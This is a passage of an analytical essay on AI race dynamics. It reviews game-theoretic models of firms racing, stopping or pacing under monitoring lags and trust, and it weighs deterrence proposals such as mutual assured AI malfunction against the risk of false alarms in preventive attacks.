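The table illustrates the argument with historical cases but is weak evidence for it. Each case was chosen to match its cell's prediction, and each has other explanations. Treaty members also accept limits to get civilian technology and because they fear retaliation if they cheat, so the visible gap is only one of their reasons. South Africa's placement is odd, because its programme was decades behind those of the superpowers. "Risk" also changes meaning between cells. In the missile race it means building a large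 arsenal, whereas the model is about the chance that a new technology fails and harms everyone.

The missile race doesn't really fit the private condition either. Players in the model are uncertain but never systematically wrong, and none of them bluffs. The Americans were badly wrong, partly because Soviet leaders exaggerated. The case therefore supports a simpler argument for openness, which is that a country that overestimates its rival is calmed by learning the truth. The model leaves this benefit out, so the error in Proposition 2 doesn't affect it.

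Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a note an episode that counts against the idea that a clear lead ends a race. According to Daniel Ellsberg's history of nuclear planning, the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose.

### How decisive is the AI race?

Decisiveness should be high when developers already know how to build the technology and only need to do it faster. Emery and colleagues argue that this would be the case if running known methods with more computing power were enough to reach transformative AI, especially if the important abilities appeared suddenly at a certain scale. If progress depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, a lead in money or chips matters less, and cutting corners gives developers little advantage.

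The same race can change as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough that American officials could accurately forecast the remaining time, and spending on speed rose sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in m. They conclude that disclosure is safest early in a technology's development and most dangerous near the end, though the claim about early disclosure relies on the private-information results that don't hold up.

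Players choose their safety levels before they know how the race will end, so their beliefs about m matter as much as its true value. The paper warns that hype about rapid, certain progress can raise the risk by itself. A related model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* shows the size of this effect. In that model, a player that races while its rival pauses gains an advantage of (1 − s)/σ, where σ is technological uncertainty, so halving the uncertainty doubles the advantage from the same safety cut.

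Recent data suggest that leads between individual companies are short. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it held first place on the index for about a year. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), no later model has matched that run. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

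Leads between countries last longer. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones has been smaller since January 2026, averaging four months in Epoch AI's comparison.

A lead compounds if the leader can use it to move faster and pull away. The index shows little sign of this. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, more than twice the pace of models without step-by-step reasoning. But the index is only a constructed scale, and a steady rise on it could hide a growing advantage in something that matters more, such as automating AI research.

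Short leads make the AI race look less decisive, since being ahead this month is a poor predictor of being ahead in three months. They also mean that the leading companies are nearly tied and can all see it, and openness does the most harm in that situation. How much harm depends on how the race ends. If the first company to cross some threshold wins, a seven-week lead could be enough, even though no earlier lead of that length brought a lasting advantage.

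The published rankings also lag behind the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag, because firms keep their newest systems private for a time. A change at the top of the index may therefore reflect when a system was released more than a change in who is ahead.

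## The case that a rival's pace must be visible

Developers in the static models choose only once, so none can slow down in the hope that a rival will follow. Yet people in the industry discuss this hope. At Davos, Amodei agreed with Hassabis that a pause by everyone would be better for the world, but added that an agreement to pause would be very hard to enforce. The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University have since published two models of the problem. In each, two firms watch each other over time, and a single disaster would end both firms' profits.

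In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm may learn too late that a rival has stopped, and this delay hurts whoever stops first. Firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* may instead learn too late that a rival has sped up, which rewards whoever cheats.

### How far the race goes when both firms can see

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh begin with two firms whose technology advances at the same speed until they stop. Stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is developing, the hazard rate depends on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology improves. Once both have stopped, the hazard ends and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

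A firm whose rival has already stopped can earn its current profit forever by stopping too. If it continues a moment longer, all its future profits rise by a small percentage, but it may lose everything. It should therefore continue only while its own progress raises its profit at a faster rate than the hazard rate.

The race has a ceiling, the point at which two level firms would each make this calculation and stop. No equilibrium goes beyond it if the firms see each other perfectly. A firm that stops at the ceiling knows that its rival will see this, face the same calculation and stop too. Continuing could only bring more danger and a stronger rival. The race also has a floor, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never made any progress.

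The ceiling can still be dangerously high. In one of the paper's examples, the prize a firm competes for grows at a rate of 0.3 with its own technology, and the firm's share of it depends on how far ahead it is. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If the firms could bind themselves to stop together, their best stopping point would be a technology level of 1.0, after running a 22 per cent risk of disaster. With moderately strong competition for shares (γ = 1 in the paper), the floor is 1.9 and the ceiling is 3.5, so the risk of disaster is between 44 and 78 per cent, even though neither firm can hide anything from the other.

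### When news of a stop arrives late

Suppose instead that a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random monitoring lag with mean 1/ω. The news is reliable, but it doesn't include when the rival stopped. Until the news arrives, the firm cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a simple case in which a firm's profit is e^(αxᵢ − βxⱼ), where xᵢ is its own technology and xⱼ is its rival's. α measures what the firm gains from its own progress, and β measures what it loses from its rival's. The hazard rate λ is constant and greater than α, so firms that could observe each other perfectly would stop at once.

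Take α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1 and a discount rate of r = 0.3, the rate at which a firm marks down future profits. (The paper's own figures use r = 0.1, which breaks its stated condition that r must exceed α − β.) A firm's prospects, as multiples of its current profit, are then these:

| What the two firms do | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 3.33 |
| Both race forever | 0.95 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | 0.65 |

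If the rival will stop as soon as it hears the news, stopping first is worth

0.65 + 2.69 / (1 + 1.55 × mean lag)

This comes to 1.70 with a mean lag of 1, well above the value of racing, but only 0.81 with a mean lag of 10. The break-even lag is (λ − α + β)/(rα), or 5 in this case. If news takes longer than that on average, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race endlessly and disaster is certain. Stopping immediately is also an equilibrium, because each firm would stop if it expected the other to do so. With a mean lag shorter than 5, every equilibrium ends in a stop.

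This standard is surprisingly lenient. At a hazard rate of 1, two racing firms can expect disaster after one unit of time, yet monitoring can lag by five times that long and still rule out endless racing. Firms accept the risk because they value a safe future so much more than a short race. A higher hazard rate makes them tolerate even slower monitoring, with a break-even lag of almost 12 at λ = 2.

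Even with fast news, each firm would prefer to stop second. The firm that stops first freezes its technology, while its rival keeps improving until the news arrives. In an August 2026 revision, Fudenberg and Koh call the result a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give in.

The wait is short, though. In the example, with a mean lag of 0.1, a firm gains about 0.2 by stopping second instead of first, but loses 2.5 for each unit of time that both firms keep racing. After about 0.08 units of time, the loss exceeds the gain. Halving the lag roughly halves both the gain and the time worth waiting. The race therefore overshoots the ceiling by an amount of order 1/ω, which shrinks in proportion to the lag once the lag is short.

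Fudenberg and Koh prove a guarantee for more general profits and hazards, but it is much weaker than this example suggests. With the same numbers, it applies only when the mean lag is below 0.05. At a lag of 0.01, it limits the average overshoot to 0.18, or 18 times the lag.

### A rival that may never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would stop once it heard the news. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for a type of firm that never stops, whatever it learns. Each firm's trust is the probability p it assigns to its rival being rational, and this can fall into one of three zones. Separating two ways in which rational firms might end the race helps explain these zones.

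A firm can stop first in the hope that its rival will stop too. This works well against a rational rival, but against one that never stops it is worth 0.65, compared with 0.95 for racing. The sooner a rational rival learns that the firm has stopped, the sooner it responds, so the firm can take the risk with less confidence that its rival is rational.

Alternatively, both firms can plan to stop on the same date. Each is then tempted to keep going until it hears that the other has stopped. If the rival is the never-stopping type, holding out leaves the firm 0.31 better off. If the rival has stopped as planned, holding out needlessly prolongs the danger until the news arrives, which leaves the firm 1.59 worse off at a mean lag of 4 but only 0.60 worse off at a lag of 0.5. Faster news therefore makes holding out more attractive, so a joint stop requires more trust.

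With the same numbers as before, the minimum values of p are these:

| Mean lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 82% |
| 2 | 19% | 47% |
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 47% | 16% |

When trust is below both thresholds, no rational firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When trust is high enough for stopping together but too low for stopping first, an immediate joint stop and endless racing are both equilibria. Above the threshold for stopping first, there is no equilibrium in which both firms are certain to race forever. For mean lags below about 0.86, stopping first needs less trust than stopping together, so the middle range disappears.

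Suppose two firms each think there is a 22 per cent chance that the other is rational. With a mean lag of 2, they can stop together. If better monitoring cuts the lag to 1, 22 per cent is below both thresholds and they race to ruin. At a lag of 0.5, stopping first becomes worthwhile, so the race can end again. The harmful range is a lag between about 0.6 and 1.4. The paper's own illustration has the same pattern at a much lower level of trust, about 8 per cent.

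Fast detection restores a different kind of stop, in which one firm stops first and the other follows. This outcome is fragile when trust is barely high enough for a firm to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that the chance of two rational firms racing forever is at most (ℓ̄/ℓ)², where ℓ is the odds that a firm is rational, p/(1 − p), and ℓ̄ is the odds needed for a firm to stop first. With a detection lag of 0.5 and trust (p) of 22 per cent, the limit is 81 per cent. At 50 per cent trust, it falls to about 6 per cent.

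In this example, better monitoring can backfire only if trust is between about 16 and 27 per cent. Firms with so little trust are in a bad position anyway, because if their beliefs are right, the rival will probably race on regardless. But the range moves up when the technology is less dangerous. At a hazard rate of 0.6, only slightly above α, it runs from about 57 to 70 per cent, which is closer to the trust a government might place in a rival it half believes. The danger of backfiring is therefore greatest where firms have only a slight reason to prefer a joint stop.

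Drawing on the paper in *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks a slowdown would require companies to share information about their development. He thinks it would also need tools to verify both that information and the slowdown itself, much as nuclear arms control has. He sums this up as "trust, but verify". The order of those steps matters in the model because waiting to verify can make a joint stop fail.

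The same difficulty affects Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause, which a Lawfare article quotes. They require several well-resourced laboratories in different countries to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others have stopped. If each laboratory insisted on verification before stopping, none would stop. An agreement would have to set a date for everyone and check compliance afterwards, or name who stops first. Anthropic adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The article warns that antitrust law might condemn such a pause before any of these details mattered.

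### Slowing down without stopping

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* drops the strong assumption that a stop is permanent and lets firms change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh wrote this second paper after Amodei's call in September 2026 to pace the frontier. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the full racing speed of 1. Pacing means developing at speed g, so that capability never gets ahead of safety. If the leader's capability is already ahead of safety, the danger continues during a pause until safety catches up.

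Profits have the same form as before, e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where A is capability and α is greater than β. When two equally capable firms both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, compared with g(α − β) when both pace. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate but exposes the firms to disaster.

Suppose α = 0.3, β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and r = 0.2, and the hazard rate jumps to a constant λ as soon as capability passes safety. Pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/0.15, or 6.67 times current profit. Racing forever is worth 1/(r − α + β + λ) = 1/(0.1 + λ) times current profit, which is 5 times at λ = 0.10 and equals the value of pacing at λ = 0.05.

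If the hazard instead rises as capability moves further ahead of safety, it has no single rate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* summarises it with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give a firm the same payoff from endless racing if capability started level with safety. The effective hazard depends on the firm's patience, because an impatient firm gives little weight to the high risks that come late in a race.

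Fudenberg and Koh then look for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the current position of the two firms and of safety:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.05 | Racing; firms level with safety cannot pace forever |
| Between the two limits | 0.05 to 0.15 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.15 | Pacing; racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium |

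The upper limit concerns a firm leading a rival that always races. If the leader slows to the safe pace, its growth falls by (1 − g)α, but it avoids the danger for as long as it keeps its lead. Above the limit, slowing is worthwhile even though the rival keeps racing.

Between the limits, the value of slowing down depends on what the rival does next. In the paper's example, which uses different numbers, the limits are 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is level with safety and slightly ahead of its rival. Slowing down leads to permanent safety if the rival will pace once it has caught up. But if the rival will keep racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader, less than the 0.3448 it gets from racing immediately. Slowing down is the same first move in both cases, so the leader has to know how the rival will respond to decide whether to make it.

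### Hidden progress inside a laboratory

So far, this second model has assumed that a firm sees at once when its rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag of fixed length L. Rivals can see only deployed models, and only deployed models bring profits and danger.

Suppose both firms have been pacing and one secretly starts to race at date 0. Nothing changes in public until date L, when its first faster models appear. Its rival then starts racing too, but the rival's faster models come out only at date 2L. The cheat thus competes against a slower rival from date L to date 2L. After that, both advance at the same speed and the cheat has a permanent lead of (1 − g)L.

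The example's numbers make the payoff from cheating easy to calculate, counting from date L. While the rival's public models are still advancing at the slower speed, the cheat's profits grow at 0.3 from its own progress and shrink at 0.1 from the rival's. The discount rate of 0.2 exactly cancels the difference. At λ = 0.10, only the chance of disaster reduces the value of those profits, so this period is worth 10(1 − e^(−0.1L)). The open race that follows is worth 5, multiplied by the e^(−0.1L) chance of surviving until it begins. Together, these come to

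10 − 5e^(−0.1L)

With no lag, cheating is worth 5 and pacing is worth 6.67, so pacing is better. As the lag grows, the value of cheating rises towards 10. It reaches 6.67 at a lag of about 4.05, where e^(−0.1L) is 2/3. At that point, the cheat accepts a one-in-three chance of disaster before its rival's response reaches the market. If it survives, its profits are 50 per cent higher than in a level race.

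Proposition 4 of the paper turns this comparison into a general result. Below the lower hazard limit, no degree of openness makes pacing possible. Between the limits, pacing is an equilibrium as long as the lag is short enough. Above the upper limit it is an equilibrium at any lag, since cheating wouldn't pay even if the rival never responded. (The middle case also requires that the hazard never rise above the upper limit.) The same calculation with other hazard rates gives these results:

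| Hazard rate λ | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | None; pacing fails even with no lag |
| 0.06 | 0.68 |
| 0.08 | 2.2 |
| 0.10 | 4.05 |
| 0.12 | 6.8 |
| 0.14 | 13 |
| 0.15 or more | Any lag |

If a unit of time is a year, pacing at λ = 0.06 survives a lag of about eight months. OpenAI's three-week delay in announcing that it had resumed training would be well within that limit, but a laboratory's secret use of a system for a year would exceed it. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that visibility matters most when the danger is moderate. Shortening the lag could help a lot in that case, for instance by letting an outside evaluator work inside the laboratory.

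The threat behind this result is a race that might destroy both firms, but in the middle case a firm would carry it out. Once a rival has broken away, a firm that gives up one unit of capability loses α units of log profit, and the reduction in total hazard can never make up for that loss. Racing is then its best response whatever it believes about the rival's hidden progress. Above the upper limit, pacing doesn't rely on a threat. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, each firm paces no matter what it sees.

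### What the results depend on

The models in both papers have only two firms. The argument for a ceiling under perfect observation extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows that all the others will see it. The results on delay and trust don't extend so easily. The hazard depends on the firm furthest ahead, so the danger continues if even one firm never stops. If a laboratory has four rivals and gives each an independent 80 per cent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all four are willing is only 41 per cent.

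The firms also have identical payoffs and the same top speed, which matters most when one of them is ahead. In the pacing equilibrium, a follower races until it catches up, and then both pace together. The leader has to let the follower catch up, so a government that would accept a slowdown only because it expected to keep its lead could not use this equilibrium. If the leader is too far ahead of safety, it will refuse, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued risk.

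The assumption of a known hazard is harder to defend. In the example, pacing can survive a lag of four units if both firms believe that λ is 0.10, but it cannot survive at all if they believe it is 0.04. If one firm believes λ is 0.10 and the other believes it is 0.04, the second will race however closely the first watches it. With better monitoring, the first firm would only learn sooner that it was in a race. Similarly, in *Racing to Ruin*, a rational firm that believed the hazard rate was below α would behave just like the type that never stops.

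Uncertainty about the hazard can also give firms a reason to hold back. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when competing firms deploy AI that may be unsafe. First-mover advantages can lead firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also delay to learn from a rival's experiments without taking the risk themselves. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model never have this reason to wait, because they have nothing to learn from each other about the danger.

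*Cooperating against Catastrophe* treats the speed of safety progress as outside anyone's control, and its results are very sensitive to that speed. At λ = 0.06 and g = 0.5, the longest tolerable lag was 0.68. Pacing would fail at every positive lag if safety slowed to g = 0.4, and would survive any lag if it sped up to g = 0.8. A policy that accelerated safety research could therefore do more than one that made laboratories transparent. In practice, firms help determine this speed by choosing how much to spend on safety. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn make that choice part of the competition in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper described by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). But their firms choose only once, so the model cannot show how firms would react to one another's pace.

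*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that the danger ends when development does. If a system remained dangerous after development ended, a firm would face the existing hazard whether or not it stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that it would then stop only when the growth of its profit from further progress fell to λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is how fast the hazard rises with technology. A constant hazard, however severe, would not stop anyone. If the hazard grew exponentially at a rate of 0.4, this expression could never exceed 0.4, so a firm with α = 0.5 would race forever. In the original model, it would stop when the hazard rate reached 0.5. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology would prolong the race, because firms would have less expected future profit to protect.

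In both models, the firms lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to the rest of society would find it easier to pace. Firms that care only about profit may instead use a clear view of each other to take turns, with one racing while the other waits. If r + λ is less than α, as in the example at λ = 0.06, both can earn more this way than by pacing. The threat of an all-out race sustains this arrangement, as it can sustain pacing, but taking turns carries a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid.

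Finally, joint racing remains an equilibrium in the model with hidden development at every lag and every hazard rate. This is consistent with the earlier result that racing in every situation stops being an equilibrium above the upper limit, because that result depends on a leader being able to make itself safer for a while by slowing down. If two firms are level and one is certain to race, the other would lose profit by slowing down without reducing the danger. Shortening the lag therefore allows firms that already expect restraint from each other to maintain it, but does not stop firms that expect a race from racing.

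## Deterrence and preventive attack under uncertainty

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm can respond to a rival's progress only by changing its own speed. A government can also threaten the rival's project. If the threat works, both sides hold back and the government doesn't have to carry it out. But a government that misreads what its rival is doing may attack a project that posed no danger.

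### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the best-known case for such threats. It focuses on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument for deterrence and answer its critics. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Its promises would not reassure those rivals, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds. If every state expects such sabotage, trying to build superintelligence first no longer looks worthwhile.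 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could retaliate after being attacked. MAIM relies on prevention instead, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Prevention requires much more information, because a state has to judge an unfinished project rather than respond to an attack that has already happened.

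Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that deterrence must be maintained. They want states to agree on a ladder of increasingly serious responses, discuss what would trigger them, allow some verification and avoid hardening their projects in ways that suggest they are preparing to seek dominance. Their main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and build their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence can hold for some years, until states agree on something more stable.

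### What each side has to see

A short calculation shows what the threat requires. Suppose a developer gains G if it crosses the red line undisturbed. If its rival attacks, it loses the forbidden project and also suffers a further loss L. The rival attacks with probability h if the developer crosses the line and with probability f if it doesn't. Crossing is then worth (1 − h)G − hL, and holding back is worth −fL. The threat deters the developer if

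(h − f)L > (1 − h)G

With h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, deterrence works as long as G is less than eight times L. If mistaken attacks become more common and f rises to 0.5, the limit falls to four times L. A developer that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back. Deterrence therefore requires that the threatening state can recognise restraint and that the developer believes it can.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess the proposal in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman et al. object that a state that stops is about as badly off as one that is attacked, since it loses its AI programme in both cases. L in the formula is then close to zero, so a state with any chance of success should carry on.

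Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie the threats to especially risky work such as a recursion. A state that avoided such work could keep the rest of its AI programme and would have something to lose in an attack. That makes L larger, but it gives the observing state the harder task of telling a forbidden recursion from permitted AI research, which may use the same chips, buildings and staff.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development, identifies a similar requirement in *Refining MAIM* (2025): there must be a level of progress that outsiders can monitor and interrupt in time to prevent more capable systems.

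### What observers may miss

Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this requirement is hard to meet. Arnold supports the aim of MAIM but thinks its proponents focus too much on chips, computing power and data centres. China might stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud service, and the United States might mistake this for a sprint towards superintelligence. A major advance could instead come from a new algorithm or a more efficient way to learn from data, with no visible build-up.

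Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it with much less infrastructure than American frontier models required, and senior American officials said they were surprised. The case shows that intelligence agencies can miss progress in algorithms, but R1 was far from superintelligence, so it isn't evidence that a developer could reach that level with so few visible resources.

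Projects may also be spread across many laboratories and sites. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect AI-assisted verification to help if development becomes less centralised, but Arnold replies that the tools may arrive after a critical threshold has passed. He also thinks China would see more of American development than the United States would see of China's. American laboratories have had poor security, whereas China's leading firms are probably harder to infiltrate. Chinese developers publish many models openly, which partly offsets this difference.

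The red line itself may be hard to locate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages of AI improving AI are arguably already visible, because coding agents do so much of the engineering. Recursive self-improvement may therefore arrive gradually. The paper adds that AI, unlike aircraft or missiles, "escapes easy counting", so two governments could look at the same systems and disagree about which side was stronger.

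Even a clear sign is useful only if it comes early enough. Hendrycks and Khoja cite David Abecassis's objection that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. They reply that most projections are for months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if the start of a recursion proved too late a trigger.

Spying could make matters worse. AI Frontiers points out that an agent who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal its methods, so the rival has good reason to treat monitoring as theft. A developer that fears sabotage also has a reason to understate its progress. Secrecy and disinformation would protect its project but make reassuring reports less believable.

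Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government could attack even if it had never read their proposal. However, they expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage in self-defence. If that happened, governments would find it easier to act on a false alarm, so the proposal could increase the harm from bad intelligence even though it didn't cause it.

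### How often an alarm would be false

Suppose 5 per cent of rival projects are near a decisive threshold. An indicator flags 90 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, 50 are near the threshold, and the indicator flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 flagged projects, or 32 per cent, are near the threshold.

Whether a state should attack a flagged project depends on the losses from the two possible mistakes. Let F be the loss from attacking a harmless project instead of leaving it alone, and let M be the loss from missing a real breakthrough instead of stopping it. Attacking has an expected loss of 0.68F, and waiting has an expected loss of 0.32M. A state that wants to minimise its expected loss attacks if M is more than about 2.1 times F.

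Suppose a flagged project has a 32 per cent chance of being a real threat, and let F be the loss from a mistaken attack and M the loss from a missed breakthrough. With F = 100 and M = 200, the expected loss is 68 from attacking and 64 from waiting, so the state waits. If M rises to 300, the expected loss from waiting rises to 96 and the state attacks. A government that thinks a missed breakthrough would be ten times as bad as a mistaken attack would strike even if the chance of a real threat were only 10 per cent. At the 32 per cent chance in this example, about two in three of its attacks on flagged projects would be mistakes.

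The result is sensitive to the starting share and to the false-alarm rate:

| Share of projects near the threshold | Near projects flagged | Other projects flagged | Chance that a flag is correct | State attacks if M/F is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% | 2.1 |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% | 11 |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% | 0.44 |
| 5% | 99% | 10% | 34% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 90% | 2% | 70% | 0.42 |

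Improving the indicator to catch nearly every dangerous project would hardly make its warnings more reliable. Cutting false alarms from 10 to 2 per cent would help much more, because most projects are harmless. But a government has no sample of 1,000 rival projects from which to calculate these rates. Its estimate that 5 per cent of projects are dangerous would be a judgement about a few laboratories, and two reasonable analysts could start from 1 and 20 per cent and reach opposite conclusions.

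A state may also be able to wait for a second, independent reading and attack only if that one is positive too. With F = 100 and M = 300, waiting is better than attacking at once unless the chance that a truly dangerous project succeeds in the meantime is above 59 per cent. With M = 1,000, that threshold falls to 10 per cent. Abecassis disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja about the speed of a recursion, and this speed affects whether a state should wait to check its evidence. The second reading must also be independent, because two estimates based on the same chip purchases would probably be wrong together.

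### Watching a programme approach completion

Governments usually watch a weapons programme for years before deciding whether to attack. Bas and Coe model this in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). An earlier version, also by both authors, is a chapter of Coe's dissertation, *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012), which gives the mathematics.

State B is trying to build nuclear weapons, which requires mastering two stages. In each period, B masters the first stage with probability ε and, once it has done so, masters the second with probability λ. State A sometimes learns which stage B has reached and otherwise learns nothing. A then chooses whether to attack or wait.

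Attacking ends the programme but costs both sides. Waiting lets A drive a hard bargain for now, because B expects better terms once it has the weapons. But B cannot credibly promise not to use its later strength, which political scientists call a commitment problem. If A knows that B has reached the second stage, and the two have no agreement to stop the programme, A attacks when

p − c_A + X(p − pₙ) > 1 + X(c_A + c_B), where X = δλ/(1 − δ)

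Here p is A's chance of winning a war now, and pₙ is its chance once B has nuclear weapons. The two states' costs of war are c_A and c_B, and δ is how much a state values a payoff next period compared with the same payoff today. The 1 stands for everything in dispute between them, which is the most A could obtain by waiting. (Coe's commentary on this condition reverses the two outcomes at one point, but the formal statement is correct.)

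If p = 0.8, pₙ = 0.5, each side's costs are 0.05 and δ = 0.95, A attacks when λ is above about 6.6 per cent, or equivalently when it expects B to finish within about 15 periods. It would not attack if it expected B to take 20.

A usually has to estimate B's stage, and with these numbers it still prefers to wait while B's chance of finishing in the next period is below 6.6 per cent. Suppose ε is 30 per cent and λ is 10 per cent. B's chance of finishing in the next period is then 3 per cent in the first stage and 10 per cent in the second. If A last heard that B was in the first stage, its estimates change like this as time passes without news:

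| Periods without news | Chance that B is in the second stage | Chance that B finishes next period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 28% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 47% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 60% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 77% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 94% | 9.6% |

After three periods without news, A may be ready to attack, though there is still a 40 per cent chance that B is in the first stage. A might wait a little longer for news. A report that B was still in the first stage would end the crisis and return A's suspicion to zero. Coe thinks this pattern might fit Iraq in the 1990s, when the United States repeatedly prepared for war until inspectors found that Iraq's programmes were still rudimentary. Chance can also produce a surprise, as when the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949, well before the United States expected.

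In Coe's simulations, better intelligence makes mistaken wars much rarer but usually makes war more likely overall, because A detects more programmes in the second stage. When intelligence is very poor, improving it can instead make war less likely, because it encourages A to wait for more information. A rival expected to master the first stage quickly is less likely to end up with the weapons, because A attacks sooner.

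Two of the model's assumptions may not hold for AI. Bas and Coe assume that A knows how fast B's programme tends to advance, which is one of the main things observers of AI disagree about. They also assume that everyone learns of B's success immediately, for instance from a nuclear test, but a laboratory could keep an AI breakthrough secret for a time. In the example, if success were invisible, there would be a 14 per cent chance after three silent periods that B had already succeeded, and an attack might come too late.

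A state could try to negotiate instead. In separate work, Bas and Coe find that deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when success seems near. The later deal has to be more generous, so a developing state that expects one may refuse an early offer and continue its programme. If the same applied to AI, a government could not assume that a rival approaching a red line intended to cross it.

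### Why a threat may weaken when it works

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) study states that choose whether to build up their military power. If everyone can see the choice, the threat of preventive war deters a build-up and peace holds. If a state can hide its investment, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rivals find out. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is building one.

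In the false-alarm example, with F = 100 and M = 300, a state attacks a flagged project only if it thinks there is at least a 25 per cent chance that the flag is correct. If 5 per cent of projects are initially near the threshold, that chance is 32 per cent, so the state's threat to attack is credible. If the threat then deters so many developers that only 2 per cent of projects are near the threshold, the chance falls to 16 per cent and the state would no longer attack. Developers that realised this would have less reason to hold back.

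Attacking just breaks even when the share of secret attempts is about 3.6 per cent, so the threat of attack cannot reliably keep the share below that level with this indicator. If the indicator never gave false alarms, every flag would prove a real attempt, and the state would attack when it saw one, however rare real attempts became. This corresponds to the transparent case in Debs and Monteiro's model. MAIM needs something close to that transparency, at least for the activities it forbids.

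### When ambiguity makes states cautious

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have said that the United States might respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. The analogy is only partial, because everyone would notice if the power grid failed, but an observer may not know whether anything has happened in a secret AI project.

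Doubt about when a state would attack is distinct from doubt about how far its rival has got. To illustrate the first, suppose a developer can raise its capability from 50 to 100 and gains one unit of value for each unit of capability. It knows that its rival will attack once its capability reaches some threshold in this range, but every threshold is equally likely. If attacked, the developer loses L units of value but keeps its gains. If L is 100, it stays at 50, where it is safe. It would have gone up to 75 if it had known that the red line was there, so ambiguity makes it more cautious in this case.

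If L is only 40, however, going from 50 to 100 raises the developer's payoff from 50 to 60, even though an attack is certain. The developer would have stopped at a clear red line at 75, because crossing it would have lowered its payoff from 75 to 60. In this example, a vague red line restrains the developer more than a clear one when L is above 50, but less when L is between 25 and 50. A government that can inflict only mild losses should therefore state its red line clearly. A government that can threaten severe losses should also do so if the other side might cross by accident.

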